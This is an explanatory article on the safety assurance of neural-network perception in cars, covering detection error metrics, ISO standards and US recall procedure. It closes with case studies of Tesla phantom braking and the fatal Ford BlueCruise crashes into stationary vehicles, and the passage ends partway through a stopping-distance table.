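# Safety assurance of learned perception in cars: adaptive cruise control, automated parking and object detection

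## How cars perceive the road and what their makers must show

Learned perception is the part of a car's driving system that uses trained neural networks to identify objects, positions and free space from sensor data. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a computer changes the weights step by step until the outputs match examples that people have labelled, such as street images with a box around every pedestrian. Carmakers build these networks into functions that keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, brake in an emergency, park the car or drive it with nobody at the wheel. Safety assurance means finding out whether such a function is safe enough to sell, and giving regulators and the public good reason to believe the answer.

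A perception system can miss a real object or report it too late (a missed detection), or it can report an object or hazard that is not there (a false detection). A missed detection can kill a person in front of the car, and a false one can make the car brake hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. Both errors can occur even when every part of the car works as designed, which sets this subject apart from older kinds of car safety.

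### From sensor to brake

Cars can sense the road with cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors. A camera captures shape and colour in detail, but it does not measure distance directly and performs poorly in darkness or glare. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the time the echo takes to return, and closing speed from the shift in its frequency. It works at night and in fog, but it locates objects only coarsely from side to side and also picks up echoes from road signs and bridges. Lidar uses laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, though heavy fog or spray scatters the light. Ultrasonic sensors time the echo of a sound pulse and reach only a few metres, which is enough for parking.

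Makers combine these sensors differently. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists one mid-range radar, four short-range radars and a forward-facing camera system for the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E.

A neural network called the detector takes the camera image and produces a list of candidate objects. Each has a box (the rectangle in the image that should enclose the object), a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Further software merges boxes that cover the same object and discards those that score below a threshold set by engineers. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such boxes are right. Engineers have to check this against data, and even scores that pass the check can be wrong more often than expected in weather or places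 that the training images lacked.

A single image doesn't show how fast a pedestrian is moving, so a tracker links the box in the current frame to boxes in earlier frames and estimates her speed and direction. If the detector loses her for a frame or two, the tracker carries her position forward. Trackers commonly require several detections in a row before they open a new track, since a box that appears once and vanishes is probably noise. This removes many false detections but adds some delay.

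Sensor fusion then combines the sources into one estimate, taking class and direction mostly from the camera, and distance and closing speed from the radar. The maker has to decide how much the sensors must agree before the car responds, and unneeded braking is much worse than an unneeded chime. According to the NTSB, the Mach-E's emergency braking requires fused camera and radar data, while its collision warning can sound on radar alone if the object is moving.

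Finally the software extends the pedestrian's track and the car's own path a few seconds ahead and checks whether they meet. If they do, it computes the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and a gap of 28 metres, that is two seconds. Whether two seconds are enough depends on the stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers at unchanged speed during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking at a constant rate to a stop. With a delay of half a second and hard braking at 8 m/s², a car at 50 km/h stops in 19 metres. Each further second of delay at that speed adds 14 metres. From 110 km/h the car needs about 74 metres, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed. If it brakes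 gently, at 3 m/s², it needs about 171 metres.

A function that brakes gently must therefore start braking while the obstacle is still far away and small in the image, where perception is weakest. Ford representatives told the NTSB that the probability of selecting the wrong target rises at long range, and that Ford's algorithms balance this against the need to brake.

Some makers combine these stages by training a single network to plan a path from camera images. This can leave engineers with fewer intermediate results, such as boxes and tracks, to inspect after a crash.

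### Measuring detection errors

To score a detector, engineers run it on images in which people have marked the true boxes around objects. A predicted box rarely matches the true one exactly, so they measure the overlap, often called intersection over union, by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the overlap is 0.67. The prediction counts as correct if the engineers require an overlap of 0.5, a common choice. If they require 0.7, it counts as a false detection and the pedestrian as missed.

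Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. A detector that outputs 950 boxes for 1,000 pedestrians, 900 of them correct, has a precision of 95% and a recall of 90%. If engineers raise the confidence threshold and the same network outputs 800 boxes, 790 of them correct, precision rises to 99% but recall falls to 79%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better network, better sensors or more information.

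These figures are a poor measure of how safe the car is. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a false detection in one image out of 100,000 comes to about one an hour, far too many if each one triggered the brakes. Misses in successive images are strongly correlated, because low sun that hides a pedestrian in one image will usually hide her in the next. A detector with 90% recall will therefore miss the same person in ten successive images far more often than the once in ten billion times expected if misses were independent. An average over a test set also combines results for pedestrians at 80 metres and at ten, although a car at speed needs to detect the distant ones.

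### Who has to watch the road

The consequences of a missed detection depend on whether a person is supposed to catch it. The usual scale, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5 by the roles the design gives the human and the system. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip.

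| Function | What it does | Level | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | Brakes hard when a collision is imminent | Outside the scale | The driver, in a car that a person is driving |
| Adaptive cruise control (ACC) | Holds a set speed and slows to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead | 1 | The driver |
| Driver assistance (Level 2) | Steers and controls speed together | 2 | The driver, throughout |
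| Supervised automated parking | Steers and moves the car into or out of a space | Usually 2 | The driver, inside or outside the car |
| Automated driving system (ADS), conditional | Does the whole driving task | 3 | The system, with a user ready to take over |
| ADS, high or full, including driverless valet parking | Does the whole driving task and copes with its own failures | 4 or 5 | The system |

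SAE International leaves AEB off its scale of driving automation because AEB intervenes only briefly and does not perform any of the driving task continuously. ACC and AEB may share a camera and a radar, but they are separate functions with separate thresholds, so a car can fail to slow under ACC and still brake under AEB, or fail to do either. SAE calls Level 2 "partial driving automation"; it is commonly called "driver assistance", a term SAE reserves for Level 1.

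During automated parking, the driver may be standing outside the car. EVKX's *Automatic Parking Systems*, a guide on an electric-car website, classes supervised parking as normally Level 2, even when the driver is outside holding down a button on a phone. In a driverless valet system, nobody supervises the manoeuvre from beside the car.

The levels describe roles that people do not always fill. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road with ACC engaged still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Much of the dispute over Level 2 systems is about how far a maker may rely on drivers to fill a role they predictably neglect.

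All of these functions except those at Level 5 also have an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and light that the maker has specified for their use.

### Faults, and failures without a fault

Car electronics already had a safety standard before learned perception became common. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that flips, and systematic failures, such as a programming mistake in every copy of the software. Engineers analyse what each malfunction could do to the vehicle. They weigh how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the driver could control that situation. They then assign an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with the strictest requirements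 at D.

ISO 26262 mentions protecting a system with two processors that run the same computation and compare results cycle by cycle. If a circuit in one of them fails, the results differ and the system can switch to a safe state. This comparison cannot detect the error when a network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, because both processors run the network correctly on the same image and return the same wrong result. The network is working as built, but it is not good enough for that scene.

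ISO (2022) addressed this gap in ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). According to its introduction, ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and looks for deviations from it, but a system that depends on sensing its surroundings can behave dangerously without any fault. The introduction lists an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to changes in sensor input among the causes, and names machine learning as a technology for which these matter.

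ISO 21448 describes harm as the result of a chain of events that starts with an insufficiency in the system's specification or performance. For example, the specification may define the following distance for adaptive cruise control incompletely, or a sensor may have limited range. The insufficiency can have no effect for years until a specific circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. The car then behaves hazardously, and harm follows if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time. The standard gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that brakes on a highway because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

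The chain of events a maker must consider also includes misuse it could reasonably foresee. ISO gives the example of a Level 2 highway system with one weakness in its sensing and another in the camera that monitors the driver. The accident happens only if the driver is inattentive while one condition makes the car follow a wrong trajectory and another keeps the camera from noticing the inattention. A maker who follows the standard therefore cannot resolve a perception weakness by telling drivers in the manual to pay attention.

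To organise the search for such chains, the standard divides everything that could happen on the road into four areas:

- known and safe scenarios
- known and unsafe scenarios
- unknown and unsafe scenarios
- unknown and safe scenarios

Engineers start by testing a list of known scenarios. Where the system responds unsafely, they can improve it, restrict the function (for instance to lower speeds or better weather), or have it hand control to the driver. They search for unknown scenarios through long drives, simulation and field monitoring after sale, so that they can treat the unsafe ones. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, a publication of an association for automotive standards, describes the aim as proof that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and that further unknown, unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely. The remedies for unsafe scenarios differ from those for faults.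 The software company itemis points out that a second camera of the same type is a sensible backup if the first breaks, but has the same weaknesses.

Under ISO 21448, the maker sets an acceptance criterion for how unlikely harm must be. The standard's example, derived from traffic statistics, is one accident per X kilometres, with no value given for X.

Even when a target rate has been set, showing that a car meets it takes a lot of driving. If hazardous events occur at random and at a constant rate, then driving n kilometres without one shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n per kilometre (since e⁻³ is about 0.05). Showing a rate below one event per 100 million kilometres therefore takes about 300 million event-free kilometres, on roads like those customers use. Strictly speaking, a software update restarts the count unless the maker can show that the old evidence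 still applies.

### Why a neural network resists ordinary verification

Engineers normally verify software against a specification. They write down what the program must do for each kind of input, review the code line by line and run tests that exercise every part of it. Each of these steps is hard to apply to a trained detector.

Learned perception has no written specification of what each object looks like. Nobody can write out which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, because people may kneel to change a tyre, carry a mattress or stand half hidden behind a van. Developers therefore train a network on labelled examples instead of writing rules, and the examples take the place of the specification. The examples are never complete, and some of the labels are wrong.

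The network's weaknesses, like the rest of its behaviour, come from those examples. If hardly any training images show wheelchair users at night, the detector may miss them at night, but no line of code contains the mistake. A reviewer will find correct loops of multiplication and addition, and a file of weights that a human reader cannot interpret.

Measuring how much of the code the tests execute is no better. ISO 26262 defines branch coverage as the percentage of branches in a program's control flow that a test executes. A program branches at points such as "if" statements, where it can go either way. A typical detector runs nearly all of its network's code on a single photograph, so coverage can approach 100% when engineers have learned only how the detector handles that photograph. Retraining can also change weights throughout the network. Adding images of wheelchair users may fix one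 weakness but make the detector miss objects in other situations, so the whole set of tests has to run again.

Engineers can still test networks on images kept out of training and sort the results by distance, light and type of road user. They can also narrow the operational design domain (ODD) and add independent sensors. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, deals with the trained model itself. These measures give engineers statistical evidence about the situations they sampled, but they still need an argument that the results will hold on the road.

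That argument is called a safety case. It sets out structured reasoning and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a car brakes in time for pedestrians on lit city streets at up to 50 km/h. Narrower claims about detection range, braking delay and behaviour in rain support the main claim, and each rests on test results, analyses or stated assumptions. Critics can then challenge a specific point, such as the assumption that the test pedestrians resemble real ones. However, the maker usually writes the argument and selects the evidence, so much depends on who reviews it and how rigorously. The 2026 UN rules on automated driving make the safety case part of approval.

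### Approval, self-certification and recall

Europe and Japan require type approval, in which an authority uses tests and documents to examine a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. The United States instead uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that its cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum levels of performance. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not certify cars, but it buys some from dealers and tests them. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) argues that self-certification spares makers long government tests and brings new safety technology to market sooner.

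A drawback of self-certification is that customers drive the car before any authority has examined it. Type approval reveals only the weaknesses that its tests and reviewers probe. Both approaches need a rule to check the car against, but the NTSB found an overall lack of federal guidelines for Level 2 systems in the United States, so much of their oversight there depends on the law of defects.

NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) explains that, under that law, a defect relates to safety when it involves an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. A detector that works as built can still be defective, because the law does not require a broken part. NHTSA's defects office screens more than 6,000 consumer complaints a month, along with makers' reports of deaths, injuries and warranty claims, and ranks possible defects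 by frequency and severity. In its generic ranking table, a defect that can kill without warning reaches the top category at a lower frequency than one that a driver would notice beforehand. Missed detections seem to belong in the first group, because no warning light comes on when the system fails to report a pedestrian.

If the evidence warrants it, the office opens a preliminary evaluation and sends the maker a formal request for data. If it needs more information, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, which involves vehicle tests, crash inspections and sometimes questions to rival makers. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis. After that, the agency can send a letter requesting a recall and, as a last resort, order one.

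Most recalls do not require a formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations. A maker must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it, notify owners within 60 days of the report, and offer a free remedy. For learned perception, the remedy is often an over-the-air software update, so a recalled car may never visit a workshop.

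NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, went through every stage. The agency upgraded its preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis in June 2022, covering about two million cars. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators examined 956 crashes and set aside about half, either for lack of data or because Autopilot was not to blame. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency concluded that the defect was in the controls meant to keep drivers attentive, which were too weak given how much the system's design encouraged drivers to trust it. Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the analysis and opened a recall query to investigate whether the remedy worked.

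## Adaptive cruise control that brakes for nothing: Tesla, 2021–2026

From late 2021, American owners of new Teslas complained in growing numbers about "phantom braking", in which their cars braked on open highways with nothing in front of them. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE22002) on 16 February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 without a recall. The evaluation took more than four years, against the agency's target of eight months. The agency had to judge how dangerous false detections in adaptive cruise control (ACC) were when nobody had reported a crash.

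### What the drivers reported

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which opened the investigation, lists 354 complaints from the previous nine months about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars, an estimated 416,000 vehicles at the time. Owners wrote that the cars could brake rapidly without warning, at random, and often several times in one drive. The closing summary, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars. It lists 314 complaints at the opening date instead of 354 and does not explain the difference.

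In the typical complaint, a car traveling at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, and many described sunny weather with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop or leave their lanes.

The braking occurred only with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (Tesla's ACC), Autopilot or Full Self-Driving engaged. NHTSA therefore treated it as separate from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which is active even when those functions are off and sounds a warning when it intervenes. In July 2024, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) had defined the alleged defect more broadly, to include unnecessary emergency braking and false collision alerts.

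The typical figures range from gentle braking to nearly the limit of what tyres can do on a dry road. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², and losing 20 mph in one second is 8.9 m/s². In a complaint that FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'* repeats from Reuters, one owner described a drop from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second that snapped their head forward. That is a deceleration of at least 4.9 m/s².

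Data from the cars could show how many events were that hard. In the 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the speeds before and after each incident, the average deceleration, the software version and the target the system had detected. It also asked for the peak deceleration in 148 clips that an earlier review had classed as false-positive slowdowns. NHTSA extended the deadline to October 2024 because Tesla had to review incident telemetry by hand and retrieve archived data, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE22002-02* (2024). The closing summary contains none of these measurements, and the only speed losses it gives are those that drivers alleged. An outside reader therefore can't check how hard the cars braked or what the software had identified as an obstacle.

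In the summary's only remark about a possible cause, NHTSA wrote that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" the company's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The change could plausibly have caused false braking, because a shadow returns no radar echo and a system that requires both sensors to agree would not brake for it. But the agency published no comparison between cars with and without radar, so the remark shows only that the timing matched and doesn't settle the wider dispute over removing radar. Radar can also cause false braking. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a recall of more than 6,000 trucks whose software lost the setting for where the radar was mounted, so that they could brake for objects in the next lane.

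Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted the unexpected braking. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because of this decline, the lack of collisions and what it called "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

### The trade-off between false and missed detections

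Tesla could have stopped nearly all phantom braking immediately by raising the confidence threshold, but the cars would have braked late, or not at all, for some real vehicles. Choosing the threshold is hard because the software makes so many decisions.

An invented example shows the scale. None of its rates come from Tesla. Suppose the software checks ten times a second whether to brake, and starts a false braking once in a million checks:

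10 × 3,600 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.036 false brakings an hour

That is one in about 28 hours of driving, which many owners would put up with. If 695,000 cars each drive for one hour a day, though, it comes to about 25,000 false brakings a day. (The number happens to be close to the total of incidents that Tesla reported over several years, but the resemblance is accidental.)

Suppose a real emergency arises once in 1,000 hours. In that time the car brakes 36 times for nothing, so even if it never misses a real hazard, fewer than 3% of its brakings are justified. Real hazards are so rare that even a tiny error rate on ordinary road produces far more false brakings than justified ones.

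Waiting for three detections in a row prevents some false braking but also delays necessary braking. With ten checks a second, the third detection comes 0.2 seconds after the first. At 75 mph (33.5 metres per second), the car travels 6.7 metres in that time. A car that would have stopped just short of an obstacle under hard braking at 8 m/s² would instead hit it at about 23 mph.

False detections tend to recur from one image to the next, just as misses do, so requiring three in a row prevents far fewer false brakings than it would if errors in successive images were independent. With independent errors, three false detections in a row would have a probability of one in a million, cubed, and the whole fleet would brake falsely about once in 110,000 years. No real system comes near this rate. At 75 mph the car moves only 3.4 metres between checks, so the shadow of a bridge 60 metres ahead looks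 almost the same in both images. If each false detection has an 80% chance of recurring at the next check, 64% of them occur three times in a row and trigger the brakes. The fleet still has about 16,000 false brakings a day, and waiting for the two extra checks adds 6.7 metres to the stopping distance.

Cars with the same software and cameras are also likely to make the same mistake when they pass under the same bridge at the same hour. A single car that meets a row of similar shadows may brake for several of them. This would fit the owners' accounts of repeated braking in one drive, although the agency did not establish that shadows were the cause.

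Where to set the threshold depends on the harm each error does. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, M the harm of failing to brake for a real one and F the harm of braking for nothing. Braking then has the lower expected harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false braking, the car should brake whenever the probability exceeds 1%. But neither harm is constant. The harm of a false braking, F, grows with how hard the car brakes and how close the vehicle behind is. The harm of a miss, M, depends on whether the driver is watching and will brake anyway, so a maker that counts on an attentive driver can justify a higher threshold and more misses. Some makers go further and suppress ACC braking for stationary objects, which matters in the Ford BlueCruise crashes.

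Hyundai used a recall to change its braking threshold after sale. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) covers 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles whose emergency braking could act earlier than drivers expected. Hyundai gave the cause as camera software that was "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes, meaning that its engineers had leaned towards avoiding misses. By April 2026 the company had 376 reports, four of which described a closely following vehicle running into the back of a Hyundai, with four alleged injuries. The remedy is new camera software that changes when the brakes act and at what distance from the vehicle ahead. Unless the new software is also better at telling real hazards from harmless ones, the later braking will fail to prevent or soften some real collisions, but Hyundai did not publish an estimate of how many.

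Engineers can draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots, for each threshold, the share of real hazards to which the system responds against the share of harmless situations in which it also responds. Changing the threshold only moves the system to another point on the same curve, whereas better perception shifts the curve. In its investigation of false emergency braking in Honda vehicles, NHTSA asked the company for this curve and for any requirement it had set on the false positive rate (*Information Request ID EA24002-01*, 2024). A regulator can use both to see whether a maker chose its balance of errors deliberately, and whether a fix improved perception or only reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

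### What complaint counts measure

NHTSA receives a complaint only if a driver notices the braking, blames the car and writes in, and most drivers don't. When the agency closed the case, it had 1,182 complaints, while Tesla had given it reports of 25,731 incidents, about 22 times as many. The combined total without duplicates was 25,900. Tesla's figure is also a count of reports, so nobody outside the company knows how often the cars braked for nothing.

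The closing summary also gives a count of 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers, without specifying which reports it covers. If the count covers all of them, the reports came from one car in 200 in the fleet, with an average of seven per car. These cars may pass a stretch of road that triggers false braking every day, or their owners may report every incident. The two explanations imply very different rates of false braking in the rest of the fleet, and the summary contains no information that would decide between them.

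Publicity also affects complaint counts, so they do not directly measure how often cars brake for no reason. In its first letter to Tesla, on 4 May 2022, NHTSA (2022) reported 758 complaints, more than double the 354 it had announced in February. The agency thus received about 400 complaints in the eleven weeks after it opened the investigation, and only slightly more than that in the following four years. It is more likely that news of the investigation prompted owners to report events from earlier months than that the two updates Tesla released in those eleven weeks made the braking worse. The agency noted that complaints had coincided with a 2021 recall, the opening of the case and media coverage.

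The later decline in complaints needs the same caution. Owners may get used to the braking, stop using the function, or see no point in complaining again. But complaints fell from about 400 in eleven weeks to 19 in a year while nearly all the cars were still on the road, so the software probably improved. The complaints can't show by how much, or which update was responsible. A better measure would be false brakings per million miles with ACC engaged, for each software version. Tesla could estimate this from its telemetry, for instance by sampling times when a driver pressed the accelerator to cancel a sudden deceleration and checking the video for a real obstacle.

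### What the absence of crashes shows

NHTSA reasoned that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. Arithmetic supports this for ordinary traffic. At 75 mph, a vehicle two seconds behind is 67 metres back. If the Tesla loses 15 mph over two seconds and the driver behind does nothing, the gap shrinks by 6.7 metres in that time and by another 6.7 metres each second afterwards, which leaves the driver ample time to react.

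The margin is much thinner in extreme cases. A driver following half a second behind has a gap of 17 metres. If the Tesla loses 20 mph in one second and the driver behind takes two seconds to respond, about three metres remain and the vehicles are still closing at 20 mph. A crash would require hard braking, a tailgater and a slow reaction together. That combination is unlikely in any one false braking, but there may be many false brakings.

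If the 25,900 reported incidents are treated as a random sample, the 3/n rule implies that fewer than about one in 8,600 leads to a crash, since none of them did. In the invented fleet with 25,000 false brakings a day, that limit would still allow about three crashes a day, so a low risk per event is not enough to show a low overall risk. The agency's better evidence is that neither its own files nor Tesla's contained a crash after more than four years with hundreds of thousands of cars on the road.

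Some crashes could be missing from the files, because people tend to blame the driver behind for a rear-end collision, and the driver in front may never mention that her car braked by itself. Comparing these files with those from the Honda investigation is one way to test how much this matters, because the Honda complaints came through the same channel in the same years.

Five days after the Tesla case began, NHTSA opened an evaluation of about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs, based on 278 complaints and six crashes (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022). By the time the agency upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis in 2024, it had 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. With reports from Honda and other sources, the totals were 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. The wider investigation covers more than three million vehicles, according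 to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*.

About 2.4% of the Honda complaints alleged a crash. At that rate, about 28 of the 1,182 Tesla complaints would have alleged one, but none did. Honda drivers evidently do tell the agency when false braking leads to a crash, and there is no obvious reason why Tesla drivers would be much less likely to, so the Tesla events were probably milder. Emergency braking is designed to brake hard, whereas most Tesla drivers could cancel the deceleration early by pressing the accelerator. In the Honda case, the agency was still asking whether drivers had to release the accelerator fully before pressing it could override the brakes.

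Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners wrote that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. One would expect both responses if the system braked unnecessarily even though nothing in it had malfunctioned.

The agency seems to have given crashes far more weight than the number of reports. Tesla's case had about 37 reported incidents per 1,000 cars and ended at the preliminary stage. The Hyundai case had fewer than one per 1,000 but included four crashes. Hyundai first proposed a service campaign but changed it to a recall after feedback from the agency. Another Honda case, in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, went to an engineering analysis with 475 reports and three crashes. The harm can be greater in heavy trucks. The BRAKE Report's *NHTSA Expands Probe Into Daimler Trucks Automatic Emergency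 Braking Errors* gives 24 crashes and one death among 347 reports.

This fits the agency's practice of ranking defects by severity as well as frequency, and its decision on Tesla was reasonable on the published evidence. But owners whose cars often brake for nothing learn to press the accelerator when it happens, and they may also press it when the car is slowing for something real that they have not yet seen. Investigators would probably attribute a resulting crash to driver error, so the agency's count of crashes would not capture this harm.

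## Adaptive cruise control and stationary vehicles: the Ford BlueCruise crashes

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles on American highways at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Both cars were running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which combines adaptive cruise control (ACC) with automatic steering and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Ford had designed its ACC not to slow for stationary vehicles at such speeds, to avoid the kind of false braking that Tesla owners reported. That left only automatic emergency braking (AEB) and the driver to prevent a collision.

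### The two crashes

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit the back of a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The road was dry, straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, though its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit. Between 5 and 15 seconds before the crash, the driver of a Chevrolet without cruise control had changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

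Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph, 27 mph above the limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved round the two stopped cars and hit the barriers. Shortly afterwards, the Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra and the Elantra driver was getting out, and both men died. Investigators estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08.

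Investigators found no mechanical defect in either Ford, and AEB was switched on in both.

### Why stationary vehicles are hard to recognise

Radar can pick out a moving vehicle by its speed. If a car at 75 mph follows a lorry at 60, the lorry's echo gives a closing speed of 15 mph, while signs, barriers and bridges all close at 75. A stopped car also closes at 75 mph, so its echo has the same frequency shift as echoes from everything fixed to the ground. The radar can then distinguish the car from its surroundings only by position, which it measures coarsely. If we assume an error of two degrees to either side, an object 150 metres away could be anywhere in a strip ten metres wide, nearly three American lanes. Many car radars measure height even less well, so a bridge over the road can resemble an obstacle on it. The NTSB notes that makers may therefore delay or rule out emergency braking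 for a stationary object that only the radar has detected.

A camera could settle the question, but at 150 metres a car 1.8 metres wide takes up only 0.7 degrees of the view, and at night it may appear only as a pair of red lights. To tell whether the car is moving, software can measure how fast its image grows, which takes several images. A stationary car's image widens by nearly 30% in one second, compared with about 5% for a car doing 60 mph.

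According to the NTSB, Ford designed the Mach-E's ACC not to slow for a stationary vehicle when the car is going faster than 65 mph, even if the sensors have detected the vehicle. Ford's reasons were that the sensors could mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and that sudden braking for them would affect the surrounding traffic. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the cutoff at 62 mph. Neither agency explains the difference, but both cars were going faster than 65 mph.

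"Stationary" here means a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. The restriction therefore applies to a car that had already stopped when it came into range, but not to one that brakes to a halt while ACC is following it. Owners who have watched ACC slow for many queues may well expect it to handle both cases. The owner's manual warns that ACC is "not a crash warning or avoidance system", but does not mention the cutoff.

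Ford in effect set the detection threshold for these vehicles so high that ACC would not brake for them, however confident the detection. This avoided false braking but meant that ACC would miss every real vehicle of this kind, so a better detector would not have changed what ACC did in either crash. This design is defensible only if a miss by ACC does little harm, which depends on AEB or the driver intervening.

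### What the Philadelphia car recorded

In San Antonio, the module that should have stored BlueCruise's sensor data recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived. Without the data, nobody can tell whether the sensors detected the Honda. In Philadelphia, the same type of module stored data from the last two seconds before the crash, at intervals of a fifth of a second, but only for the vehicle that the software classified as directly ahead.

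| Time before impact | Vehicle ahead, from camera and radar combined | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | Moving, 71 m ahead, 4.7 m to the right | None |
| 1.8 s | Moving, 71 m ahead, 5.1 m to the right | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle | None |
| 0.4 s | Stationary, 15 m ahead | None |
| 0.2 s | Stationary, 8 m ahead | None |
| 0 s | Stationary, at the point of impact | Collision warning requested |

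The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis on its way out of the lane. For at least a second after that, the system registered no vehicle ahead, while the Ford closed from about 51 to 19 metres behind the Elantra. AEB requires a confidence score of 5 for the detected vehicle, on a scale from 0 to 5, but the score was 0 throughout. Collision warnings have no such threshold, but the software requested a warning only in the last fifth of a second, and the NTSB could not establish whether the driver received it.

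The camera software never registered a threat, so investigators concluded that the late detection of the Elantra most likely came from the radar. Yet a stored 120-by-160-pixel camera image from one second before impact shows a car in the lane and what appears to be a person beside it. The log contains no sign of a blocked lens or other camera fault. ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure, in which a sensor and its software work as built but are not good enough for the scene. Recognising the person would not have been enough, because Ford's system detects pedestrians only at speeds up to 50 mph.

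The Ford also sped up slightly, from 70.7 to 72.3 mph in the last 1.2 seconds, without the driver pressing the accelerator. ACC would speed up like this if the Genesis had been limiting the Ford's speed and the lane now seemed clear. The NTSB does not draw that inference, and the slope of the road may explain the increase instead.

In what engineers call a "cut-out", a vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped one. Cut-outs are especially difficult because the sensors get their first clear view of the stopped vehicle so late. The NTSB ruled out a cut-out in San Antonio because the Chevrolet was too far ahead to hide the Honda. In Philadelphia, two seconds of data were not enough to show when the Genesis had changed lanes.

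### How much distance the cars needed

The stopping distances below assume a half-second delay before the brakes act. The first deceleration, 7 m/s², is hard braking, and the second, 4 m/s², is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

| Speed | Stopping distance at 7 m/s² | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 74.7 mph (San Antonio) | 96 m | 156 m |
| 72.4 mph (Philadelphia) | 91 m | 147 m |
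| 45 mph (Philadelphia limit) | 39 m | 61 m |

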